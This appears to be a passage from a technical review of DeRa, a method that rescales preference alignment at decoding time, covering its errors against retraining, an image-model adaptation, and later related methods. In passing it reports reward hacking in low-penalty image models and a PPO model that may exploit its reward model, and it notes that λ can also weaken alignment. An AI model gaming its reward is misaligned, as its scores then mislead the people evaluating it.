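*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contains the figures for another comparison with retraining, though it doesn't make that comparison itself. The study used DeRa as a baseline for its own methods, and one of its models was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with DPO. An earlier paper from the same group, *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), gives the training settings as β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. DeRa at λ = 2 therefore approximates β = 0.005, and Zhu and colleagues also trained the model at that strength in a separate experiment on training settings.

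They scored the models on two sets of open-ended prompts, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Both scores are win rates against a fixed baseline, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures below are corrected for response length.

| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO at β = 0.01 | 25.20 | 45.50 |
| DeRa at λ = 2, imitating β = 0.005 | 36.53 | 58.00 |
| DPO at β = 0.005, same learning rate | 26.94 | 46.70 |
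| DPO at β = 0.005, ten times the learning rate | 6.09 | 9.70 |

DeRa correctly predicted that a weaker penalty would raise both scores, but it greatly overestimated the gain. Sampling with DeRa raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 11.3 points and the Arena-Hard score by 12.5, while retraining raised them by only 1.7 and 1.2. Developers who followed the tuning procedure and trained a second model would have missed most of the improvement they expected. Those who only wanted better responses would have done well to keep sampling with DeRa, which outscored every fully trained DPO model in the table.

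This result comes from one model at one value of λ, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, belongs to the same family as the model it judged. Still, the difference is too large for small scoring errors to explain.

The per-token approximation is probably not the main cause, since its error when extrapolating should make DeRa's effect too weak, not too strong. A likelier explanation is that the retrained model did not move as far as the theory predicts. At the exact optimum, halving β doubles the margin, meaning the extra log-probability that training gives to a preferred response over a rejected one. Kruzhilov models what happens when DPO training stops earlier, once the gradient for a pair falls below some small value τ. The margin is then

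$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

Kruzhilov fitted τ to a sweep on a Qwen3 model and got roughly 0.0006. With that value, halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 increases the margin by about 45% instead of 100%. The exact figure doesn't carry over to Qwen2.5-7B, because Kruzhilov used a different model, dataset and optimizer, but the same effect would make DeRa overshoot a retrained model.

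The model that developers get by retraining at β/λ also depends on settings that a DeRa sweep does not cover, such as the learning rate. In the last row of the table, raising the learning rate tenfold at the same β cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.94 to 6.09.

Retraining results can also depend on the random seed. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of β and found that results at β = 0.009 and 0.015 varied with the seed and could even change sign. The runs lasted only 200 steps and were scored on only a dozen small tests, so they probably exaggerate the problem. But they are a reason not to treat a single retrained model as exactly what DeRa should have produced. None of the comparisons above reports results from several models retrained at the same strength.

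### DeRaDiff: the same method for images

The most detailed measurements of error come from image generation. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, adapted DeRa to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. At each step, the model predicts a Gaussian distribution for a slightly cleaner image. DeRaDiff takes the geometric mixture of the reference and aligned models' distributions, which is again Gaussian. If the two have means μ_ref and μ_al and the same variance σ², the mixture is

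$$\mathcal{N}\big((1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}+\lambda\,\mu_{\mathrm{al}},\;\sigma^2 I\big)$$

DeRaDiff mixes the predicted means as DeRa mixes logits. Like DeRa, it is approximate, because it mixes at each step rather than over finished images.

Manujith and colleagues trained SDXL, an open image model, at six strengths from β = 500 to β = 10,000. These β values are on a different scale from those for language models. They used each model to approximate the other five and compared the average scores on 500 prompts. This gave 15 pairs with λ below 1 and 15 with λ above 1.

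Their main measure was PickScore, a model trained to predict which of two images people prefer. For λ between 0 and 1, the mean absolute error was 0.000355, or 0.15% of the average score. That sounds tiny, but PickScore barely changes from one model to the next, so the error needs to be compared with the differences between strengths. When λ is below 1, the strength being imitated is always one of the five from 1,000 to 10,000:

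| Measure | Mean error, λ from 0 to 1 | Spread of scores, β = 1,000 to 10,000 | Spread with β = 500 included |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0041 |
| HPS v2 (predicted human preference) | 0.0008 | 0.0018 | 0.0052 |
| CLIP (match between image and prompt) | 0.0016 | 0.0012 | 0.0135 |

The PickScore error is more than half the spread among the five larger strengths, and the CLIP error exceeds the spread, so DeRaDiff can't reliably rank these five. But the model at β = 500 showed clear reward hacking and scored below the rest by a margin much larger than these errors.

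For λ above 1, the mean PickScore error was 0.0049, about 14 times as large. Starting from the model at β = 2,000, DeRaDiff ranked β = 1,000 fifth out of six, although the model trained at that strength scored highest. This mistake would have mattered little, because β = 2,000, which DeRaDiff ranked first, scored only 0.0001 lower. DeRaDiff also overestimated the drop at β = 500. As with Qwen2.5-7B, extrapolation seems to have gone further than retraining did, but here that made the results worse.

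Manujith and colleagues warn that λ above 1 can make the mixture's variance invalid. That can't happen in the paper's setup, where the two variances are equal and the mixture therefore has the same variance at every λ. The larger errors more likely come from mixing step by step and from training runs that did not reach their optimum.

These results favor making the first training run at the weakest penalty worth considering, so that the sweep can stay below λ = 1. DeRaDiff worked this way even when it started from reward-hacked models. Manujith and colleagues used three of them to imitate the healthy model at β = 2,000 and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. For the worst of the three, trained at β = 250, the distance from the healthy model's images fell from 73.0 to 50.7. For the mildest, at β = 750, it fell only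 from 50.0 to 48.4. Part of the remaining distance may be noise, since even two batches from the same model differ on this measure when each has only about 1,000 images. Without a figure for that noise, it is unclear how closely the sets of images match.

Manujith and colleagues overestimate the computing time DeRaDiff saves. They calculate that replacing N training runs with one saves 1 − 1/N of the time, or 80% for five strengths and 90% for ten. This leaves out the run needed to confirm the choice, even though they recommend using DeRaDiff to find a promising range and then training there. With one such run included, the saving is 1 − 2/N, or 60% for five strengths and 80% for ten. One SDXL training run took about 336 GPU-hours, so for the six strengths in their own experiment, the training time would fall from about 2,016 GPU-hours to 672.

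## Large mixing weights, running costs and later methods

In the Qwen2.5-7B comparison, retraining lost most of DeRa's improvement, so some developers may prefer to keep generating text with DeRa. They could then set a different λ for each user or task. But DeRa would have to produce good text at the chosen λ, and every response would require two models.

### Why a large λ breaks the text

Liu and colleagues give an example of how a large λ can garble Zephyr-7b's text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the model advises against it at λ = 1 and warns that it is a crime. At λ = 10 it still refuses, but some words run together and others have stray capital letters.

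Part of the error at large λ comes from mixing token by token instead of over whole responses, but rare tokens cause a more direct problem. DeRa divides each token's aligned probability by its reference probability, raises this ratio to the power λ, and multiplies the result by the reference probability. Suppose preference training lowers one sensible token from 75% to 50%, raises another from 25% to 50%, and raises a meaningless fragment from 0.01% to 0.1%. The fragment has the highest ratio, 10, so its probability under DeRa grows from 0.7% at λ = 2 to 19% at λ = 4 and 99.97% at λ = 10.

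Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, point out that such ratios are unreliable. Preference datasets are small, so training provides little information about rare tokens, and a tiny absolute change can make a very small probability several times larger.

Common sampling limits don't solve this. For the Zephyr example, Liu and colleagues sampled from at most the 50 most likely tokens and cut off the least likely 5% of the probability. Limits applied after mixing can't remove a fragment that has already become the most likely token. Liu and colleagues also rounded both models' weights to 4 bits to save memory, which may have made the text worse. At λ = 10, DeRa multiplies any resulting error in the aligned logits by 10 and any error in the reference logits by 9.

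### Mixed results at λ = 2

Smaller amounts of extrapolation can improve a model. Zhu and colleagues ran DeRa at λ = 2 on four models trained with DPO, including the Qwen2.5-7B model discussed earlier. Each cell below gives the DPO model's score, then DeRa's. The MT-Bench scores are averages over the two turns of each conversation.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
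|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.16 → 28.63 | 26.2 → 36.3 | 7.5 → 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.20 → 36.53 | 45.5 → 58.0 | 8.0 → 8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.44 → 4.50 | 11.6 → 19.8 | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.38 → 4.50 | 15.6 → 9.9 | 7.1 → 6.8 |

Both larger models improved on every test. The results for the smaller models are harder to interpret because the published table lists identical DeRa scores for them on AlpacaEval 2 (4.50 with the length correction and 4.97 without it). Two models are unlikely to match to two decimal places on both measures, so one pair of scores may be a copying error.

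Qwen2.5-1.5B also did worse on the other two tests, so λ = 2 was probably too large for it even if its AlpacaEval 2 score is wrong. Llama 3.2 3B's Arena-Hard score rose by 8.2 points, but its MT-Bench score fell slightly below that of the reference model. These results suggest that larger models tolerate extrapolation better, but four models are too few to establish a rule, so developers should test each model before serving it at a λ above 1.

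### Filtering out rare tokens

Alignment-aware decoding, the method that Berdoz and colleagues propose, uses the same two models as DeRa but excludes rare tokens before it compares probabilities. At each step, it:

1. computes both models' next-token probabilities;
2. keeps only the tokens whose aligned probability is at least 0.1 times that of the aligned model's likeliest token;
3. picks the remaining token with the highest ratio of aligned to reference probability.

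In the example above, the cutoff is 5%, so the filter removes the fragment and the method picks the token that rose from 25% to 50%. As λ grows, the ratio of a token's aligned probability to its reference probability increasingly determines DeRa's choice, so alignment-aware decoding is equivalent to DeRa with an infinite λ, restricted to tokens that pass the filter.

Berdoz and colleagues want to remove the reference model's influence because some of it persists even in a perfectly trained aligned model. In the earlier example of two responses, alignment at β = 1 raised the better response's probability from 10% to only 23%, so the worse response remained more likely. At the exact optimum, the whole response with the highest ratio of aligned to reference probability has the highest reward at any β. In tests with β from 0.05 to 5, alignment-aware decoding lost less reward at high β than ordinary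 decoding did. The method makes the choice of β matter less, but it doesn't help developers find the best value.

Berdoz and colleagues tested alignment-aware decoding on Llama and Qwen models with six preference datasets. They trained each aligned model with DPO at β = 0.1, using low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Reward models scored the responses, and alignment-aware decoding had the highest average score in all 24 combinations of model and dataset.

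### What reward models and people prefer

One baseline in this study appears to be equivalent to DeRa. Berdoz and colleagues describe it as emulated fine-tuning with a coefficient of 4, using the reference model as both the base and the reference. If the coefficient multiplies the difference between the DPO and reference models' log-probabilities, as α does in proxy-tuning, the baseline is DeRa at λ = 4. The paper gives no formula, so the coefficient could instead divide the difference, which would make λ one quarter. The scores support λ = 4, because the baseline scored higher than the DPO model in all 24 combinations, and a λ of one quarter would normally give a score between those of the reference and DPO models.

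Berdoz and colleagues also asked 40 people to compare responses for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the Skywork dataset, collecting 502 judgments. In the table, greedy decoding means always choosing the most likely token.

| Decoding method | Reward-model score | Elo rating from human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, greedy | 7.93 | 1436 |
| DPO model, greedy | 8.45 | 1524 |
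| Baseline equivalent to DeRa at λ = 4 | 10.03 | 1513 |
| Alignment-aware decoding | 13.71 | 1610 |

The reward model scored the λ = 4 baseline well above the DPO model, but people rated the two about equally. An Elo difference of 11 points means people would prefer the baseline about 48% of the time, which is too close to an even split to distinguish with 502 judgments across several methods. Alignment-aware decoding did better than the baseline with both the reward model and people, who preferred it to the DPO model in 58.7% of comparisons. Developers who choose a large λ by its reward-model score may therefore get outputs that their users don't find any better.

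The benefit of extrapolation also depends on how far training moved the model. When Berdoz and colleagues trained all of the same Llama model's weights on Skywork, instead of only adapters, the DPO model's score rose from 8.45 to 11.5. The λ = 4 baseline then added 0.62 points, compared with 1.58 before. On UltraFeedback, another of the six datasets, the baseline now scored 0.54 points below the DPO model. Extrapolation may therefore have partly made up for training that stopped too early. Alignment-aware decoding also lost some of its lead, scoring highest in 8 of 12 combinations of fully trained model and dataset.

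Models trained with PPO gave mixed results. Alignment-aware decoding raised the greedy score from 2.09 to 4.46 on the Argilla dataset and from 1.79 to 2.68 on Nectar, but lowered it from 7.22 to 3.02 on Skywork, where the λ = 4 baseline scored only 3.48. Berdoz and colleagues argue that PPO does not preserve the gap in probabilities that their method relies on. But in theory, PPO with a KL penalty and DPO have the same optimum for a given reward and β. The Skywork model may have been far from that optimum, or it may have learned to exploit errors in its reward model, and extrapolation would then have magnified the effect.

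### Memory and speed

DeRa needs twice the memory and decoding time of a single model. At 16 bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so DeRa needs about 28 for its two models. Each model also needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new one.

Berdoz and colleagues measured the speed of alignment-aware decoding, which, like DeRa, runs two models. On one GPU, it generated text at roughly half the speed of a single model. With the two models running in parallel on separate GPUs, it reached about 75% of the single-model speed but used twice the hardware.

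If preference training changed only a LoRA adapter, the two models can share all their other weights, so the program doesn't need to keep a second full model in memory. It still has to run the network twice for every token.

### Averaging the weights

Mixing the models' weights instead of their logits avoids the extra cost. If θ_sft and θ_al are the weights of the reference and aligned models, the combined model has weights

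$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{sft}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\mathrm{al}}$$

Developers calculate the interpolated weights once for each λ and then run an ordinary model. Liu and colleagues tried this with Zephyr-7b on MT-Bench and found that it worked, but the quality was somewhat lower than with DeRa.

The two methods would agree if logits changed in proportion to weights. This is nearly true for very small weight changes, so weight averaging should work best when preference training has moved the model only slightly. For larger changes, the leading difference between the two sets of logits is proportional to λ(λ − 1), which is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1 and eight times as large in magnitude at λ = 2 as at λ = 0.5. Weight averaging is therefore a safer substitute for interpolation than for extrapolation.

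### Distilling the mixture into one model

Zhu and colleagues train a single model to imitate DeRa, a method they call training-time realignment (TrRa). The new model starts as a copy of the reference model. Training then minimizes the KL divergence between its next-token distribution and DeRa's mixture at a chosen λ:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot|x,s)\big)$$

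Here π_θ is the model in training, s is the response so far, and π̂ is DeRa's per-token mixture. Training requires both original models, but only the new one is needed afterwards.

The main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as the reference. The aligned model was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which its developers had trained from the same reference on 40,000 mathematics problems, using 3,800 hours on A100 processors. TrRa trained for only 200 steps of 16 examples each. AIME is a high-school mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

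| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.00 | 19.58 | 80.23 | – |
| TrRa, λ = 0.5 | 38.33 | 28.75 | 83.70 | 17% |
| Aligned model | 37.50 | 30.41 | 85.20 | 34% |
| TrRa, λ = 1.5 | 41.25 | 30.83 | 85.20 | 37% |
| TrRa, λ = 2 | 37.50 | 28.33 | 84.98 | 42% |
| TrRa, λ = 5 | 31.25 | 27.50 | 83.95 | 48% |
| TrRa, λ = 10 | 29.58 | 25.00 | 81.58 | 51% |

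At λ = 2, TrRa was about as accurate as the aligned model and used fewer tokens. At larger λ, responses became even shorter, but accuracy fell. The apparent gain of 3.75 percentage points on AIME 2024 at λ = 1.5 is only nine more correct answers out of 240, because each AIME score comes from eight attempts at each of 30 problems.

The λ = 10 model still solved most of the MATH-500 problems, although DeRa at λ = 10 had garbled Zephyr's text. One possible reason is that 200 steps were too few for the new model to match such an extreme mixture. A second experiment is consistent with this. Zhu and colleagues repeated the process with the model trained at λ = 2 in place of the aligned model. If each new model matched its mixture perfectly, two rounds at λ = 2 would equal one round at λ = 4, and three would equal one at λ = 8. After three rounds, accuracy on AIME 2024 was only 14.58%, about half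 that of the model trained directly at λ = 10. Errors accumulating over the rounds could also explain the low accuracy. In either case, the λ of a TrRa model describes the mixture it was trained to imitate, which may differ from what it learned.

TrRa suits developers who have already chosen a λ, since each new value needs another short training run.

### Adding a layer to a single model

Zhu and colleagues' other method, inference-time realignment (InRa), keeps λ adjustable. They copy the model's bottom layer, insert the copy before the original layers and set its output weights to zero, so that at first it passes its input through unchanged. They then train only this new layer on preference data. To generate text, they run the network with and without the new layer and mix the two sets of logits as DeRa does.

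For Qwen2.5-7B, InRa's new layer has 222 million parameters, about 3% of the full model's total, so InRa saves most of the memory that a second set of weights would need. DPO training took 50 minutes instead of 3 hours and 35 minutes. But InRa doesn't save the extra computation, because every token still goes through the shared layers twice. The key-value cache also doubles, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, and the system generates text more slowly.

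At λ = 1, InRa performed about as well as full DPO training. At λ = 2, it fell short of DeRa on the larger models, scoring 20.90 on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.99 for Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen2.5-7B, it also scored only 5.58 on the second turn of MT-Bench conversations, compared with 8.28 for DeRa. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to preference data that contained only single-turn conversations. The single-layer design probably also contributed, because the fully trained DPO model used the same data and extrapolating it with DeRa improved the second turn.

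Changing λ during a conversation, which isn't possible for a model with a fixed KL strength, removed much of the problem. Using λ = 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second raised the second-turn score to 7.71.

InRa also reports mathematics scores across a range of λ, which the Zephyr experiment lacked. As λ rose from 0 to 2, the Qwen2.5-7B model's accuracy on GSM8K fell steadily from 82.22% to 65.50%, while its TruthfulQA score rose from 56.37 to 61.05. Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K accuracy was instead highest at λ = 1. The effect of preference training on mathematical ability therefore varies between models, so developers need to measure it on their own models.

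### Access to both models

At every step, DeRa needs both models' logits for the whole vocabulary, and the two models must share the same vocabulary. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* that methods applied during decoding often need access to a model's internals, which rules out many closed systems. Developers of a closed model can use DeRa on it, but outside users who receive only text cannot.

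Users need the reference model as well as the aligned one, and another model can't simply replace the reference. Berdoz and colleagues tried replacing the reference model of an 8-billion-parameter Llama with smaller Llama chat models, in a related method called contrastive decoding. On Skywork, this scored 13.08 with a 1-billion-parameter substitute and 10.88 with a 3-billion one. Alignment-aware decoding with the true reference scored 19.27, and the DPO model alone scored 13.64. The comparison changes the decoding method as well as the reference, but it suggests that much of the benefit depends on using the model that preference training started from.

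Anyone with access to both models can also use λ to weaken alignment as well as strengthen it.

### Training without a KL penalty

Developers who drop the KL penalty for tasks with checkable answers often train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO originally included the penalty, but *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), for example, sets β to 0, citing evidence that models perform better without it. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty may restrict learning too much, and that dropping it saves the memory and computation needed to run a reference model during training.

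*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the KL penalty for models that handle both images and text. The model trained without the penalty did better on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, at most stages of training, but its reasoning gradually declined as it drifted from the reference model. The model trained with the penalty consistently did better on general benchmarks.

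Other developers change β during training. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model to write database queries, lowering β from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to 0. They wanted the penalty to keep the model's outputs varied early in training and then disappear.

If β changes during training or is absent, DeRa has no single KL strength to rescale, so λ is only a heuristic control. Developers can find a λ that works well, but they can't convert it into a setting for a new training run. To get a single model, they would have to use TrRa or average the weights.

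λ can still be useful in this role, though its effects are less predictable. Zhu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which has no KL penalty, to teach an InRa layer to give short answers, and added it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length. They describe the control over reasoning length as smooth, but most of the change came in one step. Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, the average AIME 2024 response shrank from 8,718 tokens to 712, and accuracy fell from 42.92% to 11.25%.

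A negative λ pushes the model away from short answers. Setting λ to −0.25 raised its accuracy from 51.67% to 55.00% on AIME 2024 and from 36.67% to 44.17% on AIME 2025. No positive KL strength corresponds to a negative λ, so the only way to find this setting was to try it.
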